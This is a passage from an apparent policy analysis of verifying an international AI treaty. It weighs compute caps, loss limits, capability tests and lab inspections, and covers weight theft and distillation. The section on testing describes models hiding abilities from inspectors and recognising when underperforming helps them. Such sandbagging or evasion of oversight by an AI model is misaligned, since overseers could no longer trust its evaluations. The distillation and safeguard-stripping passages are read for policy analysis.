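| 2 | 8×10²⁴ | 1.3×10²³ | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²² | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2×10²⁶ | 4.6×10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2.0 |
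| 16 | 4.1×10²⁷ | 2.4×10²⁰ | 1.7 |
| 60 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 4.6×10¹⁸ | 1.1 |

The last column is probably the most useful. After a hundredfold gain, a developer who stays at 10²⁴ FLOP can match what took 10²⁶ at the start, which is roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. If the parties lower the cap to prevent this, it will by then be 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in a week. Inspectors can reasonably be asked to find thousands of chips, but finding every group of sixteen is close to hopeless, and on the moderate guess they would have to do it in the treaty's fifth year.

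The high estimates may overstate the problem for some purposes, because MIRI's method counts every way of catching up, including distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), which a joint lab might be able to prevent. But the members of a lower tier would by definition be catching up, so a catch-up rate is more relevant to a treaty than the rate at which the leaders improve.

The size of the run also matters, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that methods at large scale improved about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.25 times a year, while at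 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain might have been only twentyfold, or 1.35 times a year. Training efficiency would therefore improve more slowly in a lower tier than at the frontier if the tier's cap were low enough. MIRI's cap is probably too high for that, since it is a hundred million times 10¹⁶ FLOP and not far below the scale at which the 2025 paper finds the large gains.

The formula also treats g as constant, but g may be rising. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at the AI developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

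### Banning better methods

MIRI acknowledges in its draft that models trained at the compute limit will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any treaty takes effect. To slow this drift, the draft would restrict research into AI algorithms that leads towards superintelligence. It would also restrict research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The Washington powers limited ships but placed no comparable restrictions on research, so naval architects were free to design the best ships they could within the tonnage.

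Such a ban would have to cover much more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes only 3.7 times. The experiment was small and its tests were fairly easy. If the result holds at larger scales, though, much of the drift comes from people collecting and cleaning text. That work is hard to define as forbidden research, and companies would still do it for the models they were allowed to train.

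If the research ban works imperfectly and holds g at 1.5, a hundredfold gain takes over eleven years, compared with about four under the moderate guess. Because even partial success would bring such a large benefit, the ban matters more to MIRI's scheme than the exact number of FLOP. It is also the hardest part of the scheme for an inspector to check.

European legislators let the Commission change the 10²⁵ compute threshold as technology develops, so that it would not become outdated. Better methods are a reason to lower it. But the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary products, and their makers have a reason to ask for a higher one.

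### Measuring loss instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting a result of training instead of its size. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better for both. By the usual convention, a loss of L means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L).

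OpenAI published its own record of model losses for the first time in 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a rise in probability from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and cross it only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

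Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the thirteen models in the record. It fitted two straight lines to the models' losses and found a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not establish a sevenfold rise in g, because loss falls both when a developer uses better methods and when it uses more compute. Finding g would require comparing the compute used to train models with equal losses, but the record gives only losses and dates. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation fits the dates, and the losses alone don't rule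 it out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

Loss is attractive for a treaty because it reflects better pretraining methods, so a cap on loss would not drift with them as a cap on FLOP does. But it has a problem like the one over British "legend" tons, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would look closer to a common limit than it was. This seems fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,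 think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and it could score models per character of text.

Cheating is a harder problem, because a developer can make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any limit based on loss. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. It would also sometimes be unclear what counted as a trick, since a company might have honest reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token. When a navy understated a ship's weight, foreign observers could check the claim by looking at how deep the ship sat in the water.

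### What the count leaves out

After pretraining, developers put a model through further stages, together called post-training. The most important is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Loss does not reflect this stage at all. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but cites this omission as a main weakness of using loss as a limit.

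OpenAI's older models show how large the effect can be. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a combined scale of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

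According to Mowshowitz, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering.

A count of FLOP can work better than loss here because the parties can add the later stages of training to the total, as California's law already does. This makes the count complete but does not restore the link between size and capability, since a FLOP used for RL may add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining. Including the later stages also makes monitoring harder. In RL the model spends much of its time producing attempts at problems, which looks a lot like serving customers from outside, and MIRI's monitors would have to distinguish the two.

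A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses when it answers, known as run-time or inference compute. A developer can let a model think for longer, or run many copies and keep the best result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time that developers adopted reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more run-time compute. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

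Run-time compute is also getting cheaper quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure tracks prices and includes cheaper hardware, so it is not another estimate of g. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lower-tier country that trained nothing new could still get more out of its permitted models each year. To stop that, a treaty would have to limit how much people use AI, but MIRI's draft deliberately leaves current uses alone.

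A cap on pretraining might push developers towards the stages it ignores. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how any limit works, but his prediction is consistent with how navies turned to building cruisers after the 1922 treaty limited battleships.

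### Testing what a model can do

If size is a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to test the finished model and cap its score. The score reflects gains from better data, reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. Testing could also distinguish a harmless large model from a dangerous small one.

A test shows only what a model did under the testers' conditions. Better instructions, more tools or more time to think can all raise the score, so a low score may mean that nobody tried hard enough. Developers normally try to get high scores, but under a cap they would want low ones. A company could train its model to fail certain questions, then undo the training after the inspectors left. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model further themselves to draw out abilities that a developer has hidden. The auditors would need access to the weights to do this.

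The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. The study shows that models can often recognise when doing badly would benefit them, though not that they deliberately do badly. Tests that rely on models not noticing this will become less reliable as models improve.

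Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of certain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular automatic test. A treaty that relied on such scores alone could ban a model for skill it did not have.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The figure for frontier models has doubled every four to seven months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). A treaty could forbid models with a horizon above, say, a week. But someone would have to choose the tasks, and the result depends on that choice, much as the Anglo-American yardstick depended on the value of a 6-inch gun. The tests also become less useful over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities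 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest survey, warns in its full title that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Kaplan would combine several measures. The Chinese account of his reply lists loss, overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. Combining them makes sense for companies that want to know when to slow down. It has the same weakness as the yardstick when used in a treaty between rivals, because the treaty would need four separate limits or an agreed way of adding the measures up.

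### Inspectors inside the labs

The measures so far are meant to reduce AI development to a number that outsiders can check. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, AI Frontiers, 2026) instead proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk around, question staff and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip activity, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI to search them.

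This would let governments limit things that a FLOP count can't measure. Inspectors could look at the jobs using the most compute and check whether AI systems were running research on their own. They could limit how long those systems worked without a human, or read the post-training datasets to see which skills a company was trying to improve.

The proposal answers the objection that a slowdown must wait for monitoring devices that protect trade secrets and that a hostile state cannot fool. Those devices are years away, and a determined government might fake a chip's workload by extracting its encryption keys or using lasers to flip bits. Choussat and Khoja reply that having an inspector in the room makes such tricks much less useful. This seems right for any lab the inspectors know about.

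The proposal makes some large assumptions. One is that no big project exists outside the inspected labs. Inspectors would check this by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips found at declared sites, with satellite images and electricity data as backup. The proposal therefore needs the same chip accounting as MIRI's draft and has the same problem when g makes small projects powerful. It also assumes that companies have few secrets left to lose, because employees change jobs, researchers publish and spies steal. Leaks are common, but a government might still refuse to give its main rival complete and immediate access. In a two-tier regime, that access could also speed up the drift, since an inspector who has read a lab's best methods knows how to get more from a permitted run.

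Choussat and Khoja point to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections were much narrower than AI inspections would be, since the visitors counted covered objects and learned nothing about their design. An AI inspector would have to see the design, because the rule governs it. The number of warheads was also a plain fact, whereas two honest inspectors could disagree about whether an experiment was safety work or an attempt to make the model more capable.

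METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial inspection. The reviewers were invited, came from the same country and posed no military threat. Even so, Lorica reports that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they found most informative. They still learned a good deal, so partial inspection has some value, but letting Chinese officials read the company's messages would be a much bigger step.

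### Looking for a natural step

All these measures rise smoothly, so negotiators have to choose where the upper tier begins. The drafters of the nuclear treaty could use a test explosion as the dividing line. An equally clear event in AI would save negotiators from choosing an arbitrary number, and would weaken Horowitz and Kahn's objection that AI has no natural level for a cap.

The best candidate is AI that can do AI research. Once models can improve their successors, each advance might speed up the next, and whoever got there first might pull away from everyone else. MIRI's draft aims to stop development before that point. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI may soon automate all AI research from the claim that progress may then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson took METR's findings on Anthropic as strong evidence for the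 first claim but only moderate evidence for the second, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

Tadepalli turns the second claim into a condition that one can try to measure. In his model, AI helps research by doing a larger share of the tasks and by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. He asks how many times each of these quantities doubles when total research effort doubles. If both numbers are above 1, each round of progress speeds up the next, and progress keeps accelerating even with no new chips or researchers. If either is below 1, progress eventually slows.

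Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The second is barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of cases. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, and the threshold is hard to locate because existing sources disagree on that rate by a factor of ten. The rate is essentially g, which also makes a compute cap hard to maintain.

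So there may be a real step, but it would make a poor border between tiers because it is a relation between rates of progress rather than a property of any single model. AI takes over research one task at a time, and in Tadepalli's model it never takes over the last one. If METR's estimate is right, AI was already speeding up work at one company in 2026, and no event marked the start. Levels of loss would be no better as borders, since a loss of 0.76 became significant only after a model at that level had produced new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

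A rule about conduct looks more practical because it would draw the line between activities that people can describe. A treaty could forbid lower-tier labs from letting AI systems run research without close human direction, whatever the model's size or score. Enforcing this would require inspectors of the kind Choussat and Khoja want, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre who is directing the work.

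### Cruisers and compute

Much of this trouble repeats the cruiser problem. Post-training and run-time compute fall outside a training cap, roughly as heavy cruisers fell outside the battleship limits. The remedy is also similar, since the parties can extend the treaty to the new activity once they notice it. The naval powers took eight years to do this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so a jump in ability that did not show up in loss took less than a year.

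The value of naval tonnage also drifted, but very slowly. The US Navy's General Board estimated that a cruiser lost half its value in twenty years, partly from wear and partly because newer ships were better. At g = 3, the value of a FLOP doubles in under eight months, about thirty times as fast. The definition of a ton lasted from 1922 until the naval treaties ended, but a compute cap would need a new figure about once a year. Governments would therefore have to let a standing body lower the cap, and commit to limits they had not yet seen.

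The difference in kind is that a better training method works at once on every chip a country already owns, while a better cruiser design did nothing for the cruisers already at sea. To use the new design, a navy had to build a new ship, which gave its rivals years to notice and respond. Larsen and colleagues also warn that methods a developer discovers but is not allowed to use will accumulate, and could be used as soon as the limit lapses or somebody breaks it. The Washington treaty required a party to give two years' notice before leaving, and Japan then took four years to build the battleship *Yamato*. The largest AI training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites.

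## Copied bomb designs and copied models

Countries that accepted a cap on AI could still try to copy the models built above it, and critics often expect a two-tier regime to fail for this reason. Bomb designs also spread from the 1940s onwards, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Much of what held the others back was physical, and physical barriers protect a trained model far less.

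### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design an atomic bomb from published sources. American officials were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might be next to build a bomb, and Livermore wanted to see whether a few capable outsiders could design one. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records.

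David Dobson and David Pipkorn began part-time, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could use the laboratory's computers but could not talk to its weapon designers. When they needed an experiment done, they wrote to a committee, which replied in writing. The organisers insisted on written exchanges so that nobody could reveal anything by looking surprised.

The three men chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki. They thought they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but implosion appealed to them more because they found it more challenging. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the whole effort at three man-years, spread over two and a half years. The design was too big for a missile but would have fitted on an aircraft or a truck. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have exploded with roughly the force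 of the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the bomb, so some doubt remains about whether the design would have worked. Two Livermore physicists wrote a critique for the same report, but the government has blacked out much of it. The Nuclear Museum says some experts doubt the designers' confidence. The three designers were also in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The experiment shows that secrecy about design was a weak barrier for a government with good physicists, which is a narrower result than the popular story of students building a bomb.

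The design was also the cheap part of a weapons program. Livermore estimated that a country wanting five to ten weapons a year would need a reactor and processing plants to make 50 kg of plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build, and running them would take several hundred staff and $10 million a year.

James Frank, who edited the report, thought even stolen blueprints were less useful than people assumed. He told officials afterwards that blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Sociologists call this missing understanding tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by working alongside others who already have them.

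### What Khan sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, built Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme from copied designs. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took home its centrifuge designs and the names of its suppliers. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate uranium-235, the rare isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238.

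From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold this technology abroad through companies in Dubai, Malaysia, South Africa and Europe. Iran bought drawings and second-hand parts. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. Iraq received an offer in 1990 but did not accept it.

Libya bought the most complete package from Khan's network. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of an improved type. Around the end of 2001 the network also supplied drawings and notes for a bomb based on a Chinese design from the 1960s. In October 2003 Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television early the next year.

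IAEA inspectors then found that Libya had finished one test group of nine centrifuges and later taken it apart. The parts for the improved machines had arrived without rotors, the spinning tubes that are the hardest component to make. The bomb drawings were incomplete, and Libyan officials said they had nobody qualified to judge them.

Libya had not enriched any uranium itself either. It had bought less than two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, with uranium-235 at or near its natural concentration. Two tonnes of the gas at natural concentration contain about 10 kg of uranium-235, and no plant can extract all of it. Libya had paid for the knowledge and much of the equipment, but it lacked the material and the engineers.

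Iran had more engineers and got more from the same purchases. It first dealt with the network in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium. The copied designs helped, but Iran took nearly twenty years to get a result from them, and other governments knew about the programme for the last few of those years.

### Why nuclear controls held

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect within about a month if that much fresh weapon-usable material goes missing. A state that knows exactly how to build a bomb still has to obtain the material, and the plants that produce it are large enough for others to find.

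Scarce material only partly explains why so few countries built nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear grant-making at a philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most countries able to build a bomb decided against it. American and Soviet alliances protected many of them on condition that they didn't build one. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. Robichaud still thinks a careful cheater with enough patience would probably succeed.

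The two explanations are compatible, because sanctions, alliances and export rules take years to have an effect, and making fissile material was slow enough to give governments that time.

### Why weights are different

Someone who copies a bomb design still has to build the bomb, but a copied file of weights is already the finished model. A computer that loads the file performs the same calculations as the developer's machines, so its answers are just as good. The new owner needs no machinists and does not have to understand why the model works. Free software can run most published models.

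The file does not contain the training data or the developer's methods, so its owner cannot simply repeat the training to make a better model. But the owner can train the copy further, which is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch.

A group of chips too small to matter for training could run a copy of a model that MIRI's treaty would have forbidden anyone to make. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about three times the compute MIRI would allow. It has 671 billion parameters in total, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could transfer that in about an hour and a half. Sixteen H100 chips could hold the model in about half their memory, though they would need nearly two years of training to reach MIRI's cap.

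### Published weights

The simplest way to get a model's weights is to download them, because many companies publish them. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released open-weight models, and the American start-up Reflection AI joined them in October 2026. Companies do this for commercial reasons, such as attracting developers to their products, whereas nobody ever had a commercial reason to give away plutonium.

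No government can take back a published model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting with the House committee on China, compared Chinese AI models with the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress had paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Inspectors can find Huawei's radios on masts, but a model can change hands several times, under new names, and end up in products whose buyers don't know where it came from.

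The committee says anyone can also strip the developer's safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. It cites reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A treaty would probably forbid the joint lab to publish weights. That would close this route for new models above the cap, but models released before the treaty would stay in circulation, and some of them would already exceed the cap.

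### Stolen weights

Theft is harder to rule out. The known cases are mostly leaks. In late February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked one of Mistral's models. A hostile intelligence service would presumably keep a successful theft secret, so the public record probably understates the problem. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery.

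Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite the tight security at Los Alamos. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that an AI project guarded equally well should expect its key ideas to leak at a similar rate, so its rivals would stay close behind.

But the Soviet bomb also shows how much the physical work mattered. Soviet agents obtained a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, and Soviet engineers built a close copy. They could not test it until August 1949, because they first had to build a reactor and make plutonium. An American intelligence report that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. Someone who stole a model's weights might need only a day to get the model running.

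The size of the file gives defenders one advantage, because a large file takes longer to copy. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a 671-gigabyte file would take nearly eight days to copy, long enough for someone to notice. A thief with physical access to the storage could avoid the limit. An international lab would have staff from many countries, and some of their governments would want the file.

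### How distillation works

Distillation copies a model's abilities without needing access to its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The training resembles pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's next token. The student has usually learned the language and many facts already, so the answers only have to teach it the extra skill.

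Developers openly use the method to make cheaper versions of their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. According to the company's technical report, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, and one of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent. DeepSeek got much worse results when it instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. That model solved only 47 percent.

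A model's reasoning is more valuable for copying it than its final answers are. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on text from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on real programming problems. Students trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent, and those trained only on summaries of it solved 71.8 percent. Replacing the full reasoning with summaries raised the failure rate by nearly half but still produced a capable model.

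Distilling a model is more limited than copying its weights. The student model learns only from the answers the distiller collects from the teacher, so questions about programming improve its programming and little else. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's training methods, and the distiller has to collect new answers when a better teacher appears. The student is also unlikely to pick up the teacher's safeguards, because distillers don't deliberately collect refusals.

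### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude on an industrial scale. The figures for them below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*; eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September it published much larger figures for Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*), and by then it was accusing seven Chinese labs (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

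| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the three together |
| Moonshot | before late February 2026 | over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 |
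| Alibaba, September report | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they should not be added together.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the labs bought access from resellers, who ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

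Training on this much data would stay well under a compute cap. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges were 2,000 tokens long, for a total of about 3×10¹¹ tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them would take about 7×10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of MIRI's limit. A lab in the lower tier could get a permit to train an open-weight model this way, and so gain much of the ability of a teacher model it could never have built itself.

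On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). It called distillation the core of their development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

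Beijing rejected this the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength and told the US to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the commerce ministry's reply that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil models, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a related charge from critics outside China, that Anthropic was hypocritical because AI companies train on other people's copyrighted work and call it fair use.

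Even if that charge is fair, the companies could still be correct about the facts. The evidence is mixed. The detailed figures come from one company, which competes with the accused and has long supported tighter chip controls. The agencies' warning is a second source, but it contains some odd claims. According to the warning, DeepSeek distilled certain American models by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Yet it dates R1 to early 2025, and its list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. Its list for Moonshot includes a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

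The numbers also vary too much to support one conclusion about all the companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small models, and could hardly be the main part of any model's training by themselves. Alibaba's 151 million could make a large difference to a model. It seems safe to conclude that distillation helped several Chinese labs keep up, but these figures don't show how far behind they would be without it.

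### What labs and governments have done since

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent. New customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to try repeatedly to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Automatic filters block requests for that reasoning, and customers pay even for blocked requests. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

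This is an improvement, but it may not be enough. One percent of 151 million exchanges is still 1.5 million, nearly twice what DeepSeek needed for its small models. Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects, and it warns that distillers will move to less protected models if other companies do not add similar protections.

Governments have done less. In April the White House issued a memo calling industrial-scale distillation a threat and promising to work with companies against it. In June, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) pointed out that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on its trade blacklist for unauthorised distillation, though Zhipu was already on the list for other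 reasons.

One of several bills before Congress would have a federal standards agency write guidance for companies on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A clause in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models distilled from them. The ban on distilled models would be hard to enforce, because a distilled model contains no part of the original model's file for an inspector to match.

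### How far behind the copies are

The most recent comparison covers only cyberattack skills. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The federal standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in such areas.

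A five-month lag in one field doesn't establish a general lag. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models, so cyber may be where its model came closest. The broader estimates are older. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months. Early in 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Many of the best open-weight models were Chinese by then, so part of the difference between the two estimates must come from the method and the period covered.

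All these figures compare models that developers had released or at least announced. A lab may be months ahead internally, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. A joint lab that kept its best models to itself would therefore start with a longer lead than these figures show. It would lose some of that lead if it offered capped countries access to those models.

### Are chips the fissile material of AI?

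Advocates of a cap reply that copied weights are of little use without chips. Robichaud thinks computing power is probably AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, since training requires large clusters that others can find. Klyman and Piliero (2024) are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, but they agree that chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan, in which member states would share AI's benefits and jointly keep chips from non-members.

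The argument is strongest for large-scale use. Sixteen H100s could run DeepSeek-V3 for perhaps a few hundred people at once. Serving a million simultaneous users would take tens of thousands of chips, and so would running a large number of AI researchers around the clock. Training a successor to a copied model also takes a big cluster. Anthropic adds that distillation uses a lot of computing power, so chip controls slow copiers too.

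Smuggling weakens the control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s running together at full speed, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025, in about eight days. In practice the chips are scattered among many owners, and no large run comes near full speed. But even 10,000 of them could pass MIRI's cap in little more than a day. The range of the estimate is also worryingly wide, given that IAEA inspectors try to account for plutonium by the kilogram.

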